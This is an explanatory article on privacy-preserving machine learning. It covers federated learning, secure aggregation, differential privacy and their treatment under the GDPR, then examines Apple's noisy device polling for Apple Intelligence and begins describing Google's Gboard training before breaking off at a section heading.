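# Minimal data disclosure and user control in privacy-preserving machine learning, and how data-protection law treats them

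## What devices send and which legal rules apply

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a group of methods for training or running statistical models on people's data without gathering that data in one place. Companies use these methods mainly on phones and laptops, which hold useful training data that owners may not want to hand over, such as typed text and photos. The device computes something from this data and sends only the result. Designs vary a good deal in how much the result still reveals, how much control the owner has, and whether the result still legally counts as information about a person.

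A company that wants to learn from the messages a person writes on their phone could have the phone send the messages themselves. The phone could instead send a noisy vote, in which the company asks whether a certain phrase occurs in the messages and the phone answers yes or no, sometimes flipping the answer at random. It could send a model update, a long list of numbers describing how the company's language model should change to better predict the owner's writing. Or it could send an encrypted query, such as a place name to look up in the company's database, using encryption that lets a server compute the answer without decrypting the query. Any of these can be called an "upload".

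Up to three parties handle an upload. A relay removes the phone's network address and forwards the traffic. An aggregating server combines uploads from many phones. The company designs the system and uses its output.

| Upload | Open to the relay | Open to the aggregating server | Open to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Network address | (no such server needed) | Every message, usually with an account name |
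| Noisy vote | Network address | Each vote, true or flipped | An estimate of how many phones hold the phrase |
| Model update | Network address | Each phone's list of numbers, or only the sum if the system uses secure aggregation | The improved model |
| Encrypted query | Network address | (nothing to add up) | Ciphertext, and the fact that some phone asked |

The table applies only if the phone encrypts its upload so that the relay cannot read it, and separate organisations run the relay and the servers. If one company runs them all, it can match addresses to votes, and users have to trust it not to.

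### Federated learning

The model update comes from federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its usual recipe. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the available phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains its copy on the data it holds and returns the changed model, or just the change. The server averages what comes back, giving more weight to phones with more data:

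new value = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that phone k returns for one of the model's parameters, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total across the phones in the round. If a phone with 100 examples returns 0.4 and a phone with 300 returns 0.8, the new value is 0.7. Phones typically take part only while charging and on unmetered wifi, so communication is the scarce resource. Letting each phone train more between uploads cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the team's experiments.

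McMahan and colleagues presented the method as a direct application of data minimisation, a principle they took from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. An update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and will generally contain much less. The server can discard each update after using it. It can also average updates without knowing who sent them, so they can travel through a relay.

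An update that discloses much less than the raw data can still reveal a lot. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model that predicts the next word of a text message. Common designs for such a model have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the owner has typed the word. Anyone who can read the raw update can therefore list the words in the owner's recent messages by checking which entries differ from zero. The update doesn't show the order of the words, but a single word, such as the name of a disease, can be revealing on its own.

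### Secure aggregation

The averaging step needs only sums, and a server can compute a sum without being able to read the individual numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues proposed doing this with random masks that cancel in the sum.

Suppose phone A holds the number 3 and phone B holds 5. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 1 is 0. A draws the random number 60, B draws 18, and they exchange these over a private channel. Both use the difference, 42, as a mask. A adds it to 3 and sends 45. B subtracts it from 5, gets −37, which wraps around to 63, and sends that. The server adds 45 and 63 to get 108, which wraps around to 8, the sum of the original numbers. The server can't learn anything about A's number from 45 alone, because every mask from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

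Two phones give only weak protection, because B holds the 5, so B and the server together can work out the 3. Real systems use large groups. Bonawitz and colleagues envisioned about 10,000 phones for each training step, out of 10 million, with every number in the update masked this way.

Much of the protocol deals with phones that drop out. If B goes offline after the exchange, the mask on A's 45 never cancels and the total is wrong. So each phone first splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the others, and enough of the remaining phones together can rebuild a missing mask. But a server could pretend that A had dropped out, collect the shares, and remove the mask from the 45 it already holds. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask, which it also splits into shares. For any given phone, the server may request shares of one mask or the other, and an honest phone never gives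 out both. If the server follows the protocol but tries to learn individual values, more than half of the phones must finish for the scheme to work. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones.

The phones must still trust the server to some extent. They cannot independently check one another's identity and must exchange their encryption keys through the server, which could impersonate them to each other during the exchange. Bonawitz and colleagues thought this essentially inevitable and suggested a public audit of the small piece of code involved. The common claim that a server "cannot" read individual updates therefore depends on the server having behaved honestly during the key exchange.

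When about a thousand phones each send a million numbers, masking increases the data each phone sends by a factor of 1.73. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) reports that the practical version of the protocol keeps working when a third of the phones drop out, and stays secure against an attacker who controls up to a third of them and can watch everything on the server. The number of pairs is a bigger problem, since 10,000 phones form almost 50 million pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a 2020 variant in which each phone exchanges masks with a limited number of randomly chosen neighbours.

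### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it doesn't limit what the total reveals. If only one person in the group has typed a rare surname, the surname still appears in the sum, and anyone who knows that only one family uses it learns something about that family. Differential privacy addresses this by adding a measured amount of random noise.

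Write M for any procedure with some randomness in it, such as casting a noisy vote or publishing a noisy total. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that any output would have been nearly as likely if that one person's data had been different. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for outputs that break the e^ε limit, and designers usually set it to zero or far below one divided by the number of participants.

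In the yes-or-no vote, the phone satisfies the definition with δ = 0 by sending the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. Suppose an observer thinks, before any vote arrives, that there is a 1% chance the owner has typed the phrase.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Chance that a vote is truthful | The observer's 1% after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
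| 8 | about 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The owner can plausibly deny the vote at ε = 1, but a denial is hardly believable at ε = 8, because the phone then sends a false vote about once in 3,000 times. More complicated procedures may reveal less than their ε permits, since ε is only an upper limit.

The limit on disclosure rises with repetition. Two separate votes on the same fact at ε = 1 can disclose as much as one at ε = 2. Users therefore learn little from a company's ε unless the company also states whether it covers one upload, a day's uploads or everything the phone will ever send, and whether it protects a single message or all of a person's data.

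The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, but NIST notes that a lack of standards makes it hard for organisations to judge a software vendor's guarantee that nobody could be re-identified. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agency's advice on how to assess such claims.

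Where the noise is added affects both the accuracy of the total and whom the phone's owner is protected against. Suppose 10,000 phones take part and 3,000 of them hold the phrase. If each phone randomly flips its own vote at ε = 1, the server receives about 4,076 yes votes. It knows the flipping rate, so it can work back to an estimate of 3,000, with a typical error of about 96 phones. If the phones instead send true votes and the server adds noise to the total before anyone sees it, the error at the same ε is only one or two phones. However, the server then holds everybody's true vote, and the guarantee protects owners only against people who see the published total. Noise added on the device also protects them against the company.

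Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each phone adds a little noise. One phone's noise is too small to protect its data alone, but the noise from all the phones adds up in the sum, which is all the server can read.

### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Whether European law regulates any of these uploads depends first on whether they are personal data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018, including to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An online identifier is enough, even without a name, and Recital 30 gives internet protocol (IP) addresses and cookie identifiers as examples. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles. Courts use them to interpret the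 articles, but they create no duties by themselves.) A company that stores noisy votes with IP addresses is therefore probably holding personal data, even though some of the votes are false.

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if there is any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to pick them out, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Otherwise, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

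Pseudonymised data is not anonymous. Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, it is data that cannot be attributed to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. Typically, the holder replaces names with codes and locks away the key. Because the key exists, the data remains personal. People often confuse pseudonymised data with anonymised data. For example, *10 anonymisation misunderstandings*, a leaflet from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), mentions a taxi dataset anonymised so poorly that it was possible to recover the original licence numbers and even identify individual drivers.

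The same data can also be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data-protection authorities agree common guidance, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and put it out for consultation. Under the draft, one should assess whether data is anonymous separately for each party that may get hold of it. The draft also distinguishes encryption from anonymisation, since encryption is reversible by design. Whether an encrypted query counts as anonymous therefore depends on whether someone with access to it could realistically decrypt it.

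### Who answers for the processing, and where it happens

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, under a contract and on documented instructions. If our company hires a firm to run its aggregating server, the company is the controller and the firm is a processor. According to the EDPB's draft, a processor has to judge whether data is anonymous from the controller's position, so the firm cannot avoid its duties by arguing that the uploads are anonymous to its own staff. Under Article 28(10), a firm that starts using the uploads for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

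The text of the GDPR suggests that these duties begin before anything leaves the phone. Article 4(2) defines "processing" as any operation on personal data, including retrieval, consultation and use, and does not require the data to be transmitted. Software that searches an owner's messages before casting a vote is consulting personal data, and software that trains on them is using it. Both are therefore processing personal data, even if what they later upload is perfectly anonymous.

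*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a joint paper by the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor and the Spanish authority, takes the same view. A provider that trains on people's devices still needs a legal basis for the local computation, and it must be open about what it does, keep the data to what is necessary and secure it. The paper is a technical briefing, not official policy, but on this point it closely follows the wording of the law. The EDPB's draft is consistent with this view, since it treats anonymising personal data as processing that needs a legal basis.

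Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts what a person does in the course of a purely personal or household activity, which gives some support to a company that argues a phone's owner is free to process whatever is on it. The exemption would seem to cover a keyboard that learns its owner's spelling for the owner's benefit alone. But it protects private individuals, and Recital 18 adds that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such household processing. The company's position therefore depends on whether it is a controller of processing on a phone whose contents it cannot see. One can argue either way for a keyboard that sends nothing off the phone. Where the company picks the question, sets the noise and collects the result to improve its own product, it is hard to see who else decides why and how the data is processed. The company can be responsible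 even if it never receives the messages, because the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case the EDPB cites, that a party can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data.

### Minimisation, purpose and design

Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and Recital 39 adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. If noisy votes are enough to find out which phrases are popular, a company will struggle to justify collecting the messages themselves, the most revealing of the four uploads. Data minimisation also applies to processing on the phone. Federated learning reduces what leaves the device, as the European Union paper points out, but it does not limit how much data the device uses for training. A program that reads ten years of messages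 when one month's would be enough therefore has a minimisation problem that masking cannot fix.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. People write messages to talk to each other, and training a keyboard is a different purpose. A controller that wants to reuse data without fresh consent normally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists the factors to weigh, including the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

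Further processing for statistical purposes does not count as incompatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, provided that the controller has the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires and works without identifiable data wherever it can. Under Recital 162's narrow definition of statistical purposes, the result must be aggregate data, not personal data, and nobody may use the result or the data behind it to support decisions about a particular person. A tally of noisy votes fits this definition well, but a trained model fits it less well because models sometimes retain pieces of their training data. If an attacker can extract somebody's messages from a model, the model is hardly an aggregate result.

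Article 25 requires the controller to build these principles into the system, both when designing it and when running it, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. Default settings must also limit processing to the data that each specific purpose needs. Article 25 comes closer than any other provision to requiring secure aggregation or differential privacy, but the only technique it names is pseudonymisation, which it gives as an example. As secure aggregation and differential privacy become cheaper and more common, a company will find it harder to justify not using them.

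### Legitimate interest and consent

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Legitimate interest is one of the two that matter most for uploads. It lets the company process data without asking if the processing is necessary for its own or someone else's interest, and if the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Under Recital 47, people's reasonable expectations count heavily in this balance. Noise and masks strengthen the company's case by reducing the harm an upload can do, but an owner who has never heard of on-device training does not expect it, however well it protects the data. Under Article 21, the owner can object on grounds relating to his or her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Many messages also reveal health, religion or political opinions,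 and Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Consent leaves the decision to the device's owner. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under Recital 32, choosing a technical setting can qualify, but silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not. A setting that is on by default therefore does not establish consent, even if the owner has seen it and left it on.

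For consent to be informed, the owner must know at least who the controller is and what the data is for. A masked gradient is hard to explain on a phone screen, and "your data never leaves your device" may leave people falsely believing that nobody is using the data. For consent to be free, the owner must be able to refuse without detriment. Article 7(4) directs particular attention to services that insist on consent to processing they do not need, which could include a keyboard that stops working unless its user joins the training. Recital 43 presumes that a single bundled consent is not free where separate consent for separate operations would be appropriate, so one "help improve our products" switch that covers votes on phrases, training on messages and lookups of photos is open to challenge.

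The company must be able to prove that the user consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so uploads that were lawful when the phone sent them remain lawful. Even if the company has a legal basis under the GDPR, the device-access rule in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device.

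## Apple's noisy polling of devices for Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features that Apple announced in 2024 for its phones, tablets and computers. It summarises emails, rewrites text and makes Genmoji, which are emoji that a model draws from a typed description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple wants to know which descriptions people type and what kinds of email they receive, so it can test and train its models on realistic examples without collecting the descriptions or emails themselves. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) links Apple's difficulty in gathering enough training data to this focus on privacy.

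In April 2025, Apple described two ways around the problem in a post called *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Both rely on noisy votes, and only devices whose owners have opted in to Device Analytics take part. That setting also lets Apple receive performance statistics and other information about how people use their devices.

### Genmoji prompts

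For Genmoji, Apple polls randomly chosen devices about whether a particular fragment, such as "cowboy hat", has appeared in a prompt on the device. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, which can be a different fragment or "no match". Apple adds up the answers and corrects for the random ones to estimate how many devices the fragment has appeared on.

Apple says it has set the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. It uses the popular prompts to check changes to its models. For example, if many people ask for Genmoji that combine several things, such as a dinosaur in a hat, Apple can test whether a new model draws them well.

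Apple's post doesn't explain where the fragments come from, and Apple can't ask about every possible phrase. It had the same problem years earlier when it wanted to discover new words people were typing. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possible ten-letter strings of upper- and lower-case letters, too many to count one by one. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, a 2017 Apple article, describes a solution in which phones reported pieces of words. A phone whose owner typed "Despacito" sent a noisy version of the whole word, a noisy version of a short piece such as "sp", and the position of the piece. Before adding the noise, the phone tagged the piece with a small number computed from the whole word. All pieces of one word carried the same tag, so the server could join popular pieces with matching tags into candidate words and then count the reports for each candidate. Apple may assemble Genmoji prompts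 in a similar way, though it doesn't say so.

### Synthetic emails

Fragments work badly for emails, which are long and rarely repeat each other word for word. Apple therefore writes the candidates itself and asks devices which one looks most like their owners' real mail. In Apple's account, this takes six steps:

1. Apple uses a large language model to write many synthetic emails on a variety of topics, without drawing on anybody's real email. One example is an invitation to play tennis the next morning.
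2. It computes an embedding of each synthetic email, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
4. Each device picks a small sample of its owner's recent emails, computes their embeddings and finds the synthetic embedding closest to them.
5. The device sends a noisy vote for that synthetic email.
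6. Apple counts the votes and uses the most popular synthetic emails as training or test data. It can also make variations on them, for example by replacing tennis with soccer, and put these to another vote.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The tennis invitation is at (0.9, 0.1), a synthetic invoice is at (0.1, 0.9), and a real email about a football match is at (0.8, 0.3). The real email is 0.22 from the invitation and 0.92 from the invoice, so the device picks the invitation as the closest. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the device compares them the same way.

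| | Genmoji | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Apple sends to the device | A question about a prompt fragment | Embeddings of synthetic emails |
| The device consults | Prompts its owner has used | A small sample of recent emails |
| The device sends back | A noisy answer | A noisy vote for one synthetic email |
| Stays on the device | The owner's list of prompts | The emails and their embeddings |
| Apple learns | Which fragments are popular | Which synthetic emails are popular |

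Even without noise, a vote for one of 100 synthetic emails could carry at most 6.6 bits of information. How much it reveals about the device's owner depends on what those emails say. A true vote for one that confirms an appointment at a cancer clinic, for example, would be sensitive. Participants' real emails also include messages from other people, who have no say in whether their messages influence a vote.

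### The research behind the email method

Apple presents the email method as an extension of recent research, and its steps closely match Private Evolution, an algorithm developed for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023). It is meant to produce synthetic data that resembles a private dataset without revealing anything about the people in it. One established approach is to fine-tune a generative model on the private data while adding noise to the training. But this requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models often don't give. Some offer fine-tuning as a service, but without differential privacy, and a customer would have to upload the sensitive data to use it.

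Private Evolution needs the model to do only two things: generate random samples and generate variations on a given sample. It starts with a batch of random samples. Each private item counts as a vote for the synthetic sample nearest to it, and the algorithm adds noise to the tally. It then draws samples in proportion to their noisy votes, has the model generate variations on them, and repeats the vote. Over several rounds, the synthetic samples come to resemble the private data. The private data never goes into the generative model, so users of the method don't have to trust the company that runs the model, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out.

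The original algorithm produced poor text. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted it with new techniques to make the generated text better and more varied. The paper illustrates the method with restaurant reviews, where each private review counts as a vote for the closest synthetic one. Apple's method is very nearly the same, but with emails instead of reviews.

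Apple's main change was to work with private data spread over many devices. In the original setting, a single organisation, such as a hospital with patient records, holds all the private items and counts the votes itself. Apple doesn't receive the emails, so each phone has to download the candidates and compare them with its owner's emails. Apple may also need many more participants to make up for the noise that each phone adds.

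### How much the noise hides

In its post, Apple gives neither ε nor the number of synthetic emails, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose phones choose among 100 variants at ε = 4, the value Apple published in 2017 for its counts of popular emoji.

The standard way to add noise to such a vote is randomised response, in which the phone sometimes replaces its true choice with a random one. If there are k variants, the phone reports its true choice with probability p and each of the other variants with probability q:

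p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

q = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

A device is e^ε times as likely to report its true choice as any other single choice, the largest ratio that differential privacy allows. Here e^ε is 54.6, so the device reports its true choice with probability p = 54.6 / 153.6 = 0.355 and each other choice with probability q = 1 / 153.6 = 0.0065. This means nearly two out of three votes are false.

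Now suppose that 100,000 phones vote and that 3% of them truly chose the tennis invitation. Of these 3,000 phones, about 1,066 report it. The other 97,000 phones add about 632 false votes for it, which makes 1,698 in total, or 1.698% of all votes. Apple can correct for the noise by subtracting the share of votes that a variant would get by chance and scaling up the rest:

(0.01698 − 0.00651) / (0.35546 − 0.00651) = 0.030

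This recovers the true 3%, with a typical error of about 0.12 percentage points from both the noise and chance variation in which phones Apple polled.

Less popular variants are harder to find because even a variant that nobody chose gets about 651 votes. That number typically varies by about 25 from one poll to the next, and each phone that truly chose a variant adds only about 0.35 votes to its total on average.

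| Phones that truly chose the variant | Expected votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 651 |
| 150 | 703 |
| 220 | 728 |
| 3,000 | 1,698 |

Roughly 150 to 220 phones must therefore actually choose a variant for it to stand out, depending on how many false alarms Apple will accept. With the lower threshold, about two of every 100 variants that no phone chose would pass by chance. These numbers are consistent with Apple's statement that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. The threshold also rises with the number of phones polled, reaching about 460 to 690 for a million phones.

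This protects rare choices in the total, but it does little for a person whose own vote someone can read. If an observer initially gives each of the 100 variants a 1% chance, one raw vote from the person's phone raises the probability of the reported variant to about 36%, much as with a yes-or-no vote at the same ε. A second vote for the same variant, based on the same emails, raises it to about 97%.

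The privacy of this polling depends heavily on whether anyone can link votes to phones. Apple says the votes it receives are not linked to an IP address or to any identifier that could lead to an Apple Account. In the system Apple described in 2017, its own server received the IP addresses and discarded them immediately. If the newer system works the same way, users are relying on Apple to discard the addresses, whereas a relay run by another organisation would prevent Apple from receiving them.

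Apple has also used a stronger design to learn what people photograph at popular places. In *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023), Apple explains that with on-device noise alone it could find only the most prominent patterns, so it combined a noisy vote with secure aggregation. Each phone splits its vote into two shares, each of which looks like random noise on its own, and encrypts each share for a different server. Each server adds up its shares from a group of 150,000 phones, and the result is readable only when the two totals are combined. Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5 million pairs of a place and a photo category this way. Nobody can read a single vote as long as no one has both servers' keys. Apple says in its 2025 post that it sees only aggregated statistics, but doesn't say whether this system produces them. If it does, the observer in the example would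 have no raw vote to look at.

### Privacy loss from repeated votes

Apple introduced differential privacy in 2016, in iOS 10 and macOS Sierra, and *Learning with Privacy at Scale* described the system a year later. By then it ran on hundreds of millions of people's devices. Apple used it to find popular emoji, new words, and websites that used too much energy or memory.

To report an emoji, the phone encoded it as 1,024 bits, only one of which was a 1, and then gave each bit about a 12% chance of flipping at ε = 4. The phone stored the result and later sent a random selection of these records, up to a daily limit, over an encrypted connection. Apple's servers removed the IP addresses, shuffled the records and counted them separately for each use case. Apple found that people often typed "lov" and "kno", and concluded that they were hitting the word suggestion above the keyboard when they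 meant to type the last letter.

The daily limit was where outside researchers saw a problem. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the system apart by decompiling its code, changing its settings and watching what the computer prepared to send. They found that each record had an ε of 1 or 2, which was in line with academic practice. But a device could send several records a day, and in the worst case their losses add up:

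| Type of data | ε per record | Records allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links were not yet active on macOS, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iOS 10, which allowed only one new word a day, it was 14. The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. There was no lifetime limit, so someone who took part for a year could in theory have 365 times the daily privacy loss. Tang and colleagues also pointed out that Apple could raise the allowance without telling anyone. Apple had already raised it by at least 29 a day in a test version of iOS 11.

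Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called a daily ε of 14 "relatively pointless" as a safeguard, 9to5Mac reported in 2017. In his example, an analyst could be about 50% sure after one day's upload that someone had a one-in-a-million medical condition, and almost certain after two. The arithmetic is right, since one upload could multiply the odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million, making them roughly even. However, the example assumes that the whole day's privacy loss concerns a single fact. The settings that Tang and colleagues found for health data on macOS allowed only two records a week, each with an ε of 1.

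Apple made a similar objection, according to 9to5Mac. It said the researchers had wrongly added up privacy losses from different kinds of data, as if Apple could connect them all. Apple said it didn't connect them or build profiles of individuals over time, and that it discarded IP addresses. The researchers replied that users would have to trust Apple on this, when the point of differential privacy is to make such trust unnecessary.

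Apple's objection is somewhat convincing for different kinds of data, because a person's emoji reveal little about which websites drain their battery. It is weaker for the same kind of data collected over many days. The digital rights group Access Now, in its commentary *Differential privacy, part 3*, credited Apple with strong protection in practice, saying that even a malicious employee would have found it nearly impossible to learn much about one user. But the group noted that nothing Apple had published refuted the finding that privacy loss had no limit over the long run.

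A later experiment measured what repeated votes could reveal if somebody did connect them. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) simulated 150,000 users who each sent one noisy emoji record a day with Apple's settings. The attacker tried to guess which of six skin tones each user preferred. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. An attacker who knew roughly how popular each emoji was overall guessed correctly 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months. The attack also ranked its guesses by confidence, and after three months the most confident 5% were all correct.

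The noise did slow the attacker, who would have done much better in the first week with the true emoji. The attack mostly failed on simulated users who rarely used skin-toned emoji and had no strong preference for one tone, and it worked best on those who used them often and nearly always in the same tone. An email vote could have the same weakness, since someone in treatment for an illness may get similar emails for months. The risk depends on how often Apple polls the same phone, which the company doesn't say.

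The attack needs a series of records that the attacker knows came from one person, and Apple says it removes the identifiers that would link them. Gadotti and colleagues argue that this defence undermines the case for the noise, because if users can trust Apple to remove all identifiers, it could collect the true emoji without harming privacy in most cases. The noise still gives some protection if the removal fails, for example because of a bug or a breach, but that protection weakens with every additional day of records.

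Apple now publishes its settings for the older uses. Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post that compares the settings of many organisations, converts them into the maximum loss per user per day:

| What Apple learns | Maximum ε per day |
|---|---|
| New words | 16 |
| Popular emoji | 4 |
| Search hints | 8 |
| Types of health data people use | 2 |
| Websites that drain energy or crash Safari | 8 |
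| Websites where people want videos to play automatically | 16 |

In the worst case, where a device uses up every allowance, the total ε is 54 a day. Ted notes that the figure for the published totals would presumably be lower, because Apple removes identifiers and shuffles the data. What appears to be an earlier version of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* implies limits of 8 a day for new words and 8 for videos, half the figures in the list. Neither document gives an ε for Genmoji or email, so users know less about the privacy loss from Apple Intelligence than about the loss from sharing data on their emoji use.

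### Changes since April 2025

When Apple published its post, it was already polling devices about Genmoji. It planned to use the same approach for the image generators Image Playground and Image Wand, and for Writing Tools, Visual Intelligence and the feature that creates video memories from photos. The email method was running only in test versions of Apple's software, and Apple said it would soon use the method to improve email summaries for people who had opted in to Device Analytics.

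Apple's current notice, *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 14 September 2026, is broader and less specific. Apple tells people who share Device Analytics that it may collect aggregated trends, "including about the content processed by Apple Intelligence", but doesn't list the features or say which of the planned extensions are running. The notice also describes another kind of upload. To suggest a ready-made Genmoji, the phone takes keywords from common phrases and fetches a matching picture with an encrypted query, so Apple learns neither the query nor the result.

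A bigger change came on the same day, when Apple released iOS 27 with a new version of Siri. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that people who turn on the new Siri see a screen asking them to help improve Siri and Apple Intelligence, with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". If they agree, Apple can use what they share to train its foundation models, the large models behind Apple Intelligence. Apple already collected such data from people who opted in, but had used it only for Siri and Dictation. In 2025, Apple had said that, as a principle, it did not train these models on users' private data or interactions. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) calls the new setting a change of course and adds that people may review the collected data.

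This suggests that polling was not enough, though it doesn't make the polling less private. Apple can learn from noisy votes that many people write about tennis, but it can't use them to obtain a recording of a request that Siri misunderstood.

### What users can see and refuse

Because Apple asks separately about Siri recordings, a person can refuse to share them and still share Device Analytics, or the other way round. AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains that people who agree can change their minds later in the settings. The noisy polls have no such switch of their own. These are the main choices that Apple offers:

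| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Share iPhone Analytics | Performance and usage data, the older noisy votes, and trends in Apple Intelligence |
| iPhone Analytics, under Location Services | Whether analytics include the device's location |
| Share With App Developers | Crash data and usage statistics for other companies' apps |
| Share iCloud Analytics | Analysis of data in the Apple Account, including snippets of email |
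| Share Audio and Text | Use of Siri data to train Apple's models |

Users can't take part in the Genmoji polling while refusing to let software compare their emails with Apple's examples. To refuse the email comparison, they have to turn off Device Analytics altogether, which also stops the performance reports and the emoji counts. According to Apple's *App Analytics & Privacy*, this automatically stops crash reports to app developers too.

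The names of the settings don't make clear which one controls the email polls. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), the notice for the main switch, mentions hardware, performance and how people use their devices and apps, but not email. Apple's *iCloud Analytics & Privacy* (2025) does mention snippets of email, which Apple analyses only after applying techniques such as differential privacy. A person who objects to any analysis of their mail could reasonably turn off iCloud Analytics and believe they had opted out, while their phone continued to take part in the polls. They would have to read the separate notice on Apple Intelligence to learn that Device Analytics covers these polls.

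People can inspect some of what their devices send. An iPhone's analytics settings include a list of reports called Analytics Data. In 2017, Apple said this list included the differentially private records and the settings used to produce them. But each vote appeared as a long string of letters and digits, from which an ordinary user couldn't identify the emoji or word. People can also turn on and export an Apple Intelligence report. Apple says this report shows requests that the device sends to Apple's cloud for processing, or to outside services connected to Apple Intelligence. Apple doesn't mention noisy votes in its description of the report, and it describes no screen that shows which fragments a phone was polled about or which synthetic emails it compared.

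Apple tells users that none of the information it collects under Device Analytics identifies them personally. Its privacy policy treats data as personal if it relates to an identifiable person or if Apple can link it to one (Apple, 2025). A later section examines the separate question of whether a noisy vote is personal data under the GDPR. Either way, the phone reads real emails to produce the vote, and an owner may object to that even if the vote reveals nothing about them.

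Like Apple, other companies offer users little choice. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their differential privacy settings and rarely let users adjust them. In 2017, Tang and colleagues asked Apple to let users set the rate of privacy loss. Few people would know how to choose a value for ε, but a switch for each use would be easier to understand. It should also be feasible, since the system that Tang and colleagues examined already kept separate allowances for emoji, new words and health data. Setting one allowance to zero would stop that use without affecting the others.

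## Google's keyboard training on phones

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for Android phones. It suggests the next word, corrects typing errors and offers to finish sentences, using small language models that run on the phone. Google trains these models on what people type. For years, phones did much of the training themselves and sent Google model updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's replacement system, which already trains models for Gboard. Phones now upload the training data itself, encrypted so that only approved software in protected hardware can open it.

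### Which phones take part and what they keep

According to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a phone takes part in training only while it is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and not in use. Phones take part by default unless their owners switch it off. Google trains separate models for different languages and countries, so a phone set to Brazilian Portuguese helps train a model with other phones like it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that these groups ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones.

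The training examples come from data on the phone. Google tells users that Gboard's personalisation feature saves to the device recordings and transcripts of what they say and type, and that they can delete these at any time. It doesn't say how long typed text stays there if they don't delete it, but it sets an 18-month limit for voice clips that people donate.

### A training round

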